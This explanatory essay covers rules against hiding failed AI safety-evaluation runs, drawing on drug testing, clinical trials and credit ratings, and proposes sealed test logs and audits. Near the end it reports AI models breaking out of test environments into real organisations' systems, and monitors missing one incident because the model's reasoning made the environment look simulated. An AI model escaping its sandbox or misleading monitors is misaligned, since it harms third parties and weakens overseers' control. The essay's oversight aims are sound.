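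Shavell's earlier work gives the objection less support than one might expect. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers, and that only buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent so that they have a reason to investigate. AI developers are sellers, but *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, because they have watched the model throughout its training.

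Lawsuits may also lead developers to run tests without keeping a record of them. In legal discovery, each side can demand the other's internal documents, so a written test result could later help show that a company knew about a danger. Polinsky and Shavell cite press reports of litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices, Ford's cars and tobacco as examples of the threat of liability for non-disclosure. At a developer worried about such a case, staff might report a result only in a meeting, or stop a run that was going badly before the software calculated a score. This would be worse than hiding a written result, because even the developer's own staff might later be unable to find out what happened.

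### Requiring the tests as well

Requiring the tests is the most direct way to keep firms from testing less when they must disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, because firms couldn't then cut back on testing. In the example, the developer would have to run the $1 million test whether or not it wanted to know the result.

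Governments require testing only in a limited way. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Polinsky and Shavell attribute such limits to regulators' imperfect knowledge.

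AI regulators face the same problem with products that change much faster. They could require a basic set of capability and safeguard tests, with a minimum standard of elicitation so that developers can't comply by testing badly. Developers would then have to run the tests on the list, but they might still choose not to test for a new danger that nobody had thought to include. For optional tests, the duty to disclose has to do less harm to the developer when the result is bad.

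### Protecting honest reports

One way to lower that cost is to stop courts from treating a good-faith report to the regulator as an admission, which is a statement the other side can use as evidence against the company that made it. If the risk of lawsuits accounted for half of the $4 million cost of a bad result, removing that risk would raise the value of the optional test from $0.9 million to $1.5 million. The developer would then run the test despite having to disclose the result. Letting the regulator keep the report confidential could also reduce the commercial cost.

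If the protection is too broad, a company could report a known danger and then use its own report to defend itself in court. The protection should therefore cover only the filing, so that a court can still examine the original test data and what the company did next. A developer that files a failed test and releases the model unchanged shouldn't benefit from having filed it.

Liability for harm also has to remain in place. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary and compulsory disclosure work equally well under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes even if it was careful. Customers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk. That result matters little for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, but for smaller harms, liability gives developers a reason to look for problems whether or not they have to report them. *Products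 Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly finds that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability after the event depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability.

### Making omission cost more than failure

A developer with a failed run will compare the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of hiding it. If reporting costs F, the penalty for omission is P, and the chance that the regulator finds out is q, reporting is cheaper when:

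q × P > F

With the $4 million cost from the example and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed $400 million. Halving the cost of reporting, as the legal protection did, halves the penalty needed. If a failed test delays release for a long time, F is much larger, and so is the penalty needed.

A heavy penalty for omitting runs may lead even an honest developer to test less. A developer that reports every run never pays it, but companies lose records by accident, and staff may make fewer exploratory runs if they fear that one missing file from an abandoned run could cost $40 million. The penalty should therefore be much lower for a gap that the developer finds and corrects itself.

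Preventing repeated tests can also push people to fake results, which is worse. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) compares researchers who can secretly repeat an experiment with researchers who must declare it beforehand and run it only once. Both groups can also fake a positive result at a cost. The model measures the quality of publishing with a score for a journal editor, who gains one point for each true claim published and loses one for each false claim.

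In Felgenhauer's numerical example, the claim has an even chance of being true and each experiment is right 80% of the time. A researcher who can repeat the experiment runs it up to four times and gives up if every result is negative. The editor's average score is 0.204. Under preregistration, the same researcher runs the experiment once and fakes a positive result if the real one is negative. The published result contains no information, and the editor's average score falls to zero. If the researcher had run one experiment and reported it honestly, the average score would have been 0.3.

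In this example, faking reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.75, on a scale where publishing a true claim is worth 1. By the model's formulas, a reduction just above 0.76 would be enough to make the researcher report honestly. The example therefore shows that a rule against hidden repeats also needs a strong penalty for fabrication, not that preregistration usually backfires.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to faking data may be running a test with such weak elicitation that almost any model would pass. This is easier than inventing scores and much harder to prove, since the developer can call the weak prompt an honest mistake. A penalty for omitted runs won't apply if the developer makes one weak run and reports the score, so the duty to disclose has to cover the test's set-up too.

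## What drug testing and credit ratings show about hidden repeat tests

AI developers could repeat a test in private and show only the result they liked. Drug makers have done this with batches of pills, sponsors of medical research with clinical trials, and bond issuers with credit ratings. Regulators have tried to stop it in those industries for decades, so there is some evidence on which rules work.

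### When a batch of pills fails

Before a US drug maker sells a batch, it tests samples for properties such as strength. It compares the results with a specification, which often comes from the United States Pharmacopeia, an official set of drug standards published by a nonprofit. For example, a sample might have to contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount of the drug. In the early 1990s, neither the Pharmacopeia nor federal regulations specified how many times a company could repeat a test after a failing result, such as 89%.

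Barr Laboratories took advantage of this. For years it discarded failing results if a retest passed, usually without a documented investigation of the failure. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised the company in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government then took it to court. The FDA argued that a batch with one failing result should be rejected unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that one bad result among many good ones needn't count as a failure. Judge Wolin (1993) accepted neither position in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*. He called it extreme to reject a batch over one tablet in a million, but ruled that a passing retest alone can't cancel a failure.

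Under the ruling, a company has to investigate before it tests again. The analyst reports the result to a supervisor, and they review the notebook, calculations and instrument together and record what they checked. The FDA's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), adds that the laboratory should keep the solutions it tested so that it can check for a suspected error on the original material. It also says analysts should not finish a test they know is spoiled just to see the result. An AI developer could likewise stop a run when a tool crashes, and record the fault before there is a score that could influence its judgment.

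The company can disregard the failing result only if it finds a laboratory error that explains it. The retest then replaces the original result, but the company keeps the original data and an explanation. Often it finds no error, because small influences on a test can't always be detected afterward. The failure then stays on the record and counts in the decision about the batch. If the investigation finds a manufacturing fault, retesting is pointless, because the first result was right.

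The FDA also recommends that companies set the maximum number of retests in advance and not adjust it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. After rejecting a batch, it can run any number of tests to find the cause. This resembles the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory runs of an AI evaluation, since the limit applies only to tests that could lead to release.

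Wolin didn't set a required number of retests, but he cited an FDA inspector's testimony that three passes out of four, or five out of six, wouldn't be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, while seven out of eight might be. He rejected Barr's rule, which let the company release a batch after one failure and two passing retests if the average of the three results was in range.

The unsafe model in the earlier example passes about 21% of its runs. If the runs are independent, then after failing once it would pass two retests in a row 4.3% of the time, but seven in a row only about once in 62,000 tries. The stricter rule would also reject more safe models. A safe model that failed its first run by bad luck would pass two retests 86% of the time, but all seven only 60%.

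### Why a company can't average a failure away

The FDA gives the example of a drug whose specification is 90% to 110%. A first test gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average of 90% meets the specification, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. The agency therefore wants companies to judge the individual results. A company may average several tests only if its written method planned for this from the start and limited how much the results could vary. Pooling a planned number of AI evaluation runs is consistent with this rule, but bringing the average down by adding runs after a failure is not.

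A drug company can sometimes release a batch despite an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The production records show nothing unusual, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The retests differ by at most 0.3 points, and the first result is more than nine points below the lowest of them, so the company can reasonably conclude that the first result was a testing error.

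AI evaluations rarely give such a clear answer. In the Monday and Friday example, the two scores differed by no more than ordinary variation, so Friday's pass is little evidence that anything went wrong on Monday. When a planned series of tests has both passing and failing results, all within the method's known variability, the FDA considers the passing results no more likely to be right than the failing ones. It advises companies to treat the average as a failure even if it falls within the specification.

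For some tests, no number of passes should outweigh a failure. One of the first ten tablets from a batch of Barr's aspirin with codeine contained 64.8% of the expected codeine, below the absolute minimum of 75%. Barr tested 50 more, all of which passed, and sold the batch. Wolin ordered a recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and nothing suggested that the first ten were unrepresentative. The test was meant to find uneven tablets, and 50 good ones don't make the bad one acceptable. Likewise, if one attack gets an AI model to explain how to make a weapon, 50 failed attacks don't show that the model's safeguard works.

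### Drug makers still test into compliance

Wolin ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches in dispute and to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown its manufacturing processes were reliable. He spared a batch of hydroxyzine capsules that had failed two kinds of test, because Barr had investigated thoroughly and found that analysts hadn't followed the protocol for one of the tests. For two years, a later consent order required Barr to report to the FDA every out-of-specification result for products it reintroduced, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*. The FDA also incorporated the ruling into its instructions for laboratory inspectors, as Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reported.

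It is much harder to tell how far the ruling changed the industry. In the 2024 fiscal year, FDA inspectors cited companies 116 times for failing to investigate discrepancies, the second most common violation (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*). That category covers much more than retesting, and the count depends on how many sites the agency inspects. The citations show that the problem persists more than 30 years after the ruling, but not whether it would have been worse without it.

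Some critics think the case made matters worse. BioPharm International argues that "testing into compliance", or repeating tests until a batch passes, became a major problem after the lawsuit, and it blames the judge's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response to them. This could plausibly happen if companies treat a number such as seven out of eight as enough to override a failure and skip the investigation that is supposed to come first.

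The FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt. Ltd* (2026), a warning letter sent in August, describes an inspection of a contract laboratory in Bengaluru that had repeatedly retested after failures. In one investigation, a sample failed the first test, a follow-up test to find the cause, and two repeats. The laboratory then switched to another instrument and reported passing results. It blamed a faulty electrode, but the FDA found no scientific justification for that explanation. In another investigation, the laboratory discarded a first failure, a failed follow-up test and five failed repeats, and blamed a weighing error and a problem with the electrode.

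The FDA has asked for an independent review of every out-of-specification result a laboratory found for US products over three years, including whether the laboratory told its customers. It can also block imports of drugs tested at that laboratory. The FDA treats contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer couldn't avoid responsibility for a hidden failure by hiring an outside evaluator.

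Inspectors could find these retests because the laboratory had recorded the failures. They had less evidence for some microbial tests, where the summary reports gave final counts but the raw data sheets had blanks. A regulator that receives only a system card is in a similar position to an inspector who sees only those summaries.

### Unpublished clinical trials

Clinical trials are much harder to hide than laboratory tests, but a drug company can run several and publish only those that went well. To get a drug approved, the company has to submit its trials to the FDA, including failed ones, but doctors usually see only what appears in journals.

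*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and three were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. The published articles also made the drugs look about 32% more effective overall. Every drug still did better than a placebo in the full data, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

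The researchers could measure this only because the companies had given a complete set of trials to an outside body. No outside body holds an equivalent set of AI test runs, so nobody can calculate how much system cards leave out.

Governments and journals responded by making researchers declare trials in advance. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. A 2007 law made sponsors of many trials register them and post their results, generally within a year of completion. Researchers also have to name a primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment.

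*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after the register opened. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

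One likely explanation is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result if they hadn't already named a different one.

However, all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes at the time. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a change in how many trials used a placebo. But large trials take years, so some published soon after 2000 must have started before the register existed. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but these figures can't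 show how much.

A 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, using four newer antidepressants. Of 15 trials that the FDA considered negative, seven appeared in journals as negative, two appeared as positive, and six were missing. That is a clear improvement on the earlier study, in which three out of 36 appeared as negative, though the drugs were different and the numbers are small.

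### A register needs someone to enforce it

Many sponsors ignored the duty to post results. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered. Sponsors had posted results for 13.4% of them within a year of completion, and for 38.3% by the end of the study period. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had met the deadline for 40.9% of 4,209 more recent trials and had reported results for 63.8% at some point. The higher rates in the second study don't necessarily show progress, because it covered only trials under clearer rules that took effect in 2017, and the two studies selected their trials differently.

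A missing result on a public register is easy to find, so the chance of detection (q in the earlier formula) was close to one. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government hadn't imposed any by the time of the 2020 study, so the penalty sponsors could expect was close to zero.

Someone also has to compare the published results with the original plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 needed a correction because their reports left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. All five journals had endorsed rules against this practice. Filing an AI developer's test plan with an agency would probably do little to prevent selective reporting if the agency never compared the plan with the system card.

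### Bond issuers and their preliminary ratings

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and a bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling bonds backed by mortgages could show them to several agencies, collect preliminary ratings and then hire only the agencies it liked. Investors didn't see the ratings the bank rejected. Even if every agency was honest, the bank could choose the rating that erred most in its favour, as a developer does when it reports only the best of several test runs.

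In June 2008, the three largest credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for initial reviews of mortgage-backed securities even if the issuer didn't hire them, and to disclose which securities they had reviewed. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that issuers using a rating to sell securities should disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained from other agencies, including oral indications. It never adopted the proposal. The European Union adopted a rule in 2009 that required agencies to publish a list of the structured products submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer went on to hire them. It later extended the rule beyond structured products.

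There is a good theoretical case for such rules. Sangiorgi and Spatt's *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias* (2017) models investors who can't tell whether an issuer has unreported ratings. Investors allow for the bias on average, but ratings still become less informative and some money goes to the wrong projects. If investors know which ratings exist, issuers have to disclose them, much as in Milgrom's account of the salesman. The practical effect of the EU rule is harder to isolate, because it arrived together with new registration and conflict-of-interest rules, after the market for these bonds had collapsed.

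Disclosure also does not stop agencies from becoming more lenient to win business. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that securities backed by pools of debt defaulted more often when they had top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's than when they had a top rating from only one. If shopping had been the main problem, those with one rating would probably have defaulted more often, since a single rating suggests that the other agency was less favourable. The researchers found signs that agencies had adjusted their ratings upwards to match more lenient competitors. If AI evaluators did the same, a complete list of the evaluators a developer had approached would show only that they all agreed.

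The European rule puts the duty to disclose on the agency, so an issuer can't hide a rejected rating by staying silent. A similar rule could help when an AI developer uses outside evaluators, but most safety tests take place inside the company, where no second organisation knows they happened.

### Why AI needs different rules

The time limits in these regimes are too long for AI. US law gives the sponsor of a clinical trial 21 days after the first participant enrols to register the trial, and generally a year after completion to report results. A developer can run hundreds of evaluations in 21 days, and may have replaced the model within a year. A declaration can limit what a developer chooses only if the developer makes it before the run and the regulator receives the results before release.

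The number of runs also makes it impractical to copy the drug rules exactly. A developer might test dozens of snapshots with several prompts each, and can't hold a formal investigation every time a result crosses a threshold. Wolin dealt with a similar problem by requiring only a short laboratory review after a single failing result, and a full inquiry after several. An AI regulator could require a brief automatic record for every exploratory run and save full investigations for confirmatory ones.

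Drug makers can publish their test methods without weakening the tests, because publication doesn't change how a tablet performs. But if an AI test's tasks get into a model's training data, the model can learn them before it is tested. A public register of AI tests would therefore have to identify each test without revealing its tasks, whereas a clinical trial register can describe what the researchers plan to measure.

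A rule copied from drug manufacturing that investigated only failures would leave most accidental errors in dangerous-capability tests uninvestigated. A drug specification of 90% to 110% has limits on both sides, so a laboratory mistake in either direction can push a good sample out of range and trigger an investigation. A dangerous-capability test has a limit on one side only, and accidents such as a broken tool usually push the score towards a pass, so the rule would need to cover passing runs too.

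The biggest difference is that AI has no agreed tests like the Pharmacopeia's. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the scientific foundations of modern AI are immature and that it lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists creating reliable experiments for each safety requirement as one of five major challenges. Without a standard test, a developer whose model fails can change the test and claim the new one is better, which may be true.

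Drug makers can change their tests too, but Wolin held that a company that modifies a standard method must validate the new version by proving it reliable for the job. An AI regulator could apply that rule even before there is a standard test. A developer that changed its hacking test after a failure would have to run the same snapshot on the old and new versions and explain any difference in the scores. The original failure would stand until the developer had done this.

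## How a complete record of test runs would work

The AI equivalent of the Bengaluru laboratory's written records of failures would be an attempt log, a record of every test run, including failed, abandoned and invalidated ones. The developer files a plan before testing and opens an entry whenever a run starts. It seals the entries so that it can't change them undetected, and explains any departure from the plan. When it decides whether to release the model, it cites every run that counted toward the decision.

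### Filing the plan

*Reproducibility* (2025) explains that preregistering a plan lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation devised after seeing the data. For a safety test, the plan should fix whatever a developer might want to adjust after a bad score: the model snapshot, test version, prompts, tools, number of runs, stopping rule, threshold, how the scores combine into one result, and which faults make a run invalid.

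*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the evaluator writes down its goals, methods and analysis, then submits this plan to a repository that records the date and time. The plan can be public or visible only to a trusted outside body. The evaluator may depart from the plan, but its final report must describe and explain each departure.

A dishonest developer could run the test first and file the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders comment on the plan before testing, because if they require even a small change, results from an earlier run won't match the revised plan. A stronger safeguard would be for an outside body to hold the test tasks and release them only after it receives the plan. The developer should also have to identify the model snapshot to be tested before it gets the tasks, or it could train the model on them before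 the test.

Elicitation is the hardest part to specify in advance, and AISI's plans leave the final prompts undecided. But a developer has access to the model throughout, so it can finish experimenting and then put the exact prompt in the plan.

Public preregistration of AI tests is still rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, has a field for it, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks checked, according to a project page on the funding site Manifund. The page's author is developing a tool to seal preregistered test plans, and so has an interest in showing that preregistration is rare. The figure also covers benchmarks in general, so it is weak evidence of what developers do internally.

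### Opening an entry when the run starts

If staff record a run only when it ends, they can stop one that is going badly and no record of it will exist. The testing software should therefore create the entry automatically when a run starts, and the servers that hold the model snapshot should reject any test without a run number. If the numbers are consecutive, a deleted run leaves a gap. A run with no recorded ending counts as abandoned until somebody explains it.

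The first part of an entry identifies the plan, the purpose of the run, the snapshot, the code version and all the settings. When the run ends, the software adds the result on each task, any refusals and errors, and the time and computing used.

Government testers already recommend much of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep full transcripts, including those of any AI model that graded the answers, and to label each run as a debugging, development or final test run. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its guidance is for outside evaluators, though, and doesn't ask for tamper-evident entries.

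The plan should define invalid runs by their faults, not their scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports tests of coding agents in which some runs broke the rules by training on data reserved for evaluation. A simple screen for suspicious gaps between two scores would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that had broken the rules, so the researchers read the flagged code instead. In two of their three studies, they counted every run and reported the compliant ones separately. This approach would also suit a safety test whenever people might dispute an exclusion.

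### Sealing the entries

The developer could still edit a log kept on its own computers. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing run 3 would change the hash of every later run. The developer sends the latest hash to an outside body at the start and end of each run. If the developer later rewrites an entry, its hashes won't match the ones the outside body holds.

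A hash alone can reveal an entry that has few possible values. A score on a 50-task test has only 51, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains, a commitment reveals nothing about its contents, and the developer can't later open it to show something different. A regulator can therefore hold commitments for years and ask the developer to open only the ones it needs.

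A company can also commit to the model itself. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes this as the standard way to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and deploying another.

For a long log, the software can combine the hashes in pairs and keep pairing the results until a single hash covers the whole log. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer can then prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by revealing only about 20 other hashes and none of the other entries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for AI systems that help assess grant applications.

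Many existing tools lack these protections. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current software produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit, and says that hashes and signatures are planned. *Hearsay* (2026) used an AI model to score sixteen software frameworks for running agents. None fully met its standard for a tamper-evident record, though they averaged 71% on nine other record-keeping properties.

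Sealing proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the outside body received its hash. A developer can still seal a false entry, or run a test without opening an entry for it.

### A sample log for the 50-task test

In this invented log, the developer from the Monday and Friday example has declared that a model reaches the threshold if it solves an average of at least 20 of 50 tasks. Snapshot A is the original model and snapshot B is the retrained one. The developer had not seen either task set when it filed the plan for it.

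| Entry | Event | Snapshot | Task set | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 40 exploratory runs on practice tasks to find the strongest prompt | A | Practice | Varied |
| Plan 1 | Five valid runs, averaged; a run is invalid if the target server fails | A | 1 | – |
| Run 1 | Completed | A | 1 | 21 |
| Run 2 | Completed | A | 1 | 18 |
| Run 3 | Invalidated: server failed after 31 tasks | A | 1 | 9 of 31 |
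| Run 4 | Completed | A | 1 | 22 |
| Run 5 | Completed | A | 1 | 20 |
| Run 6 | Completed, replacing run 3 | A | 1 | 21 |
| Decision 1 | Fail, with an average of 20.4 | A | 1 | – |
| Repair | Retraining to remove knowledge of attack code | A to B | – | – |
| Summary | 25 exploratory runs to find the strongest prompt for B | B | Practice | Varied |
| Plan 2 | Two runs of A for comparison, then five of B, under the same rules | A and B | 2 | – |
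| Runs 7–8 | Completed | A | 2 | 19, 21 |
| Runs 9–13 | Completed | B | 2 | 11, 13, 10, 12, 12 |
| Decision 2 | Pass, with an average of 11.6; cites runs 1–13 | B | 2 | – |

A reviewer can see that snapshot A failed, even though run 2 alone would have looked like a pass. The reviewer should then check the server's own error records to confirm that the server failed during run 3. The developer had nothing to gain by excluding that run. If it had kept run 3 and counted the 19 tasks the model never reached as unsolved, the first five runs would have averaged 18, a pass. The reviewer should also check for server failures in runs 9 to 13, where a brief one would have lowered the scores and helped the developer.

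The repair appears to have worked. Snapshot A averaged 20 on the second task set, close to its 20.4 on the first, so the new tasks weren't noticeably easier. Snapshot B solved between 10 and 13 of the new tasks in each of five runs. The developer got a second chance to pass by luck, but ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain five scores this far below 20.

The log includes no run in which the developer fine-tuned snapshot B to see whether the old ability came back, so the reviewer shouldn't accept this pass for a model with downloadable weights. For a controlled online service, the pass is sound if the released model matches the commitment for snapshot B.

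The system card could report all this in three sentences: "The released model solved an average of 11.6 of 50 tasks across five runs. An earlier version averaged 20.4 and failed, so we retrained it. We excluded one run because a server failed."

### Exploratory and confirmatory runs

The log separates exploratory runs, which staff use to develop or debug a test or a model, from confirmatory runs, which count towards the release decision. This separation is meant to avoid discouraging staff from experimenting.

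The two kinds of run need different tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test. At those proportions, a final test of 50 tasks requires a pool of about 170 to 250 tasks. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a developer with a large pool could reserve a larger share for the final test.

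The simplest way to abuse the distinction is to run the whole test as exploratory and declare a confirmatory run only for a snapshot that has already passed. If the tasks are the same, this is selective re-testing. A developer could also use exploratory runs to find a prompt that brings out little of the model's ability, then put that prompt in the plan. Relabelling a failed confirmatory run as debugging is harder, because the outside body already holds a commitment to the run's stated purpose.

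Under one workable rule, developers would log exploratory runs in summary, and only declared runs on fresh, held-out tasks could support a pass. The software can produce the summary automatically, with one line per run for the time, model snapshot, purpose, settings and score. Two further conditions would close most of the remaining gap. The test plan has to use the strongest elicitation found in the exploratory runs, and the release decision has to explain any exploratory score above the threshold. Such a score wouldn't automatically fail the model, since a bug might have caused it. But in a safeguards test, an attack that works in an exploratory run is a real weakness, because an outsider could use it too.

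*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, followed a similar rule on a small scale. The researchers treated everything they had already examined as diagnostic data only. Before the formal test, they fixed the tasks, scoring and stopping criteria, and limited how many times they could modify the system. They kept all failed attempts. Once they had seen the formal test data, they could not tune a later version on it and present the result as independent evidence.

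Under this rule, each round of confirmatory testing uses up a set of tasks, so a developer can try again only if someone has written new ones. The NIST programme that tests models on hidden data could eventually help, but it starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). It doesn't yet supply tasks on hacking or biological weapons.

### Looking for missing runs

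An auditor can find unlogged runs by comparing the log with records the company keeps for other reasons. Model-access records are probably the most useful, because an unreleased snapshot sits on a limited number of servers, which can record every request they receive. If each test task contains a unique string of characters, the auditor can search the requests for it and list every time somebody gave the tasks to a model. Each instance should match an entry in the log.

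Computing records provide another check. Suppose each run takes 40 hours of processor time and the log lists 13 runs, or 520 hours, but the testing team's computing account shows 600. The auditor would ask about the other 80 hours, enough for two more runs. This works only if the team has its own account, because a 40-hour run would be too small to notice in a large developer's total. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose computing records mainly as a way to find large undisclosed runs, and say that even this is technically challenging. Invoices from cloud providers, contractors and outside evaluators can reveal tests that took place elsewhere.

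Checking a random sample by hand will probably catch widespread omissions but miss an isolated one. If 2% of test sessions have no log entry, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer hid one session out of 1,000, the same sample has only a 15% chance of finding it. A program should therefore check every session against the log. Auditors can then read a sample of transcripts to assess what a program can't easily judge, such as whether an invalidated run was really faulty.

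*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a useful way to sample, though its audits check whether staff understand research done by AI. Its auditors have a fixed budget and choose some items for their importance or because of warning signs, and others at random. Auditors of a test log could examine every run close to the threshold and a random selection of the rest, so the developer couldn't predict which of the other transcripts they would read.

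Auditors should also repeat some of the logged runs, which requires the developer to keep old snapshots available. If snapshot B averages 12 in the log but 19 when an auditor uses the recorded settings, the log is wrong or incomplete. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that lasting access to the same model lets outsiders repeat tests and makes cherry-picking harder. At present, evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

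Interviews can reveal test runs missing from the records. An auditor could separately ask several engineers how many times they ran the test and what happened after the first bad score. A run would then stay hidden only if everyone who knew about it gave the same false answer.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. They expect a "moderate assurance" audit, which includes testing logs, computing records, interviews and repeated evaluations, to detect cherry-picked results. But this audit could miss sophisticated fraud because it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. Only the highest level, with tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure, is designed to detect deliberate selective disclosure. In January 2026, they considered that level infeasible.

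### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

In July 2026, Anthropic showed that a large developer can search its old test runs quickly. Just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July to check whether Claude had done anything similar. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The review covered 141,006 runs in total, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

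The incidents began in April, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests noticed them at the time. Anthropic could find them later because it generally stores transcripts of its benchmark tests.

The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering files for METR's planned independent investigation. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

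The review is good evidence that a company, at least one of Anthropic's size, can store and search transcripts on this scale. It is weaker evidence that a company could prove its records are complete, because a search of stored transcripts can't find a run the company didn't store. The August discovery also suggests that auditors need the files themselves, not just the results of the developer's search. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

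AI can miss problems when it reviews transcripts. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the main incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. An auditor who uses AI to search for hidden or mislabelled runs should therefore have people read a sample of the transcripts the AI does not flag.

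### Runs made off the record

Staff could reword the tasks to remove the identifying string, or have a contractor run them elsewhere. If snapshots can be reached only through the logging system, casual off-the-record testing becomes difficult, but a group with administrator access could still bypass the system.

A developer can also pick out a snapshot that is likely to pass without running the safety test. Scores on an ordinary coding benchmark might predict which of ten snapshots will do worst at hacking, and the developer could then enter only that one for the confirmatory run. The log should therefore list every snapshot the developer considered for release. This kind of selection does less harm than hiding a failed run, because the chosen snapshot still has to pass on fresh tasks.

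### Volume, secrecy and cost

The outside body can store a hash of each transcript instead of the transcript itself. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all 481 million of the transcripts Anthropic searched would take up about 15 gigabytes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes fixed-size records for similar reasons, in fields such as clinical trials. The developer still has to keep the full transcripts, which can be long. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer could save space by discarding the transcripts of exploratory runs sooner than those of confirmatory runs, subject to any legal retention period.

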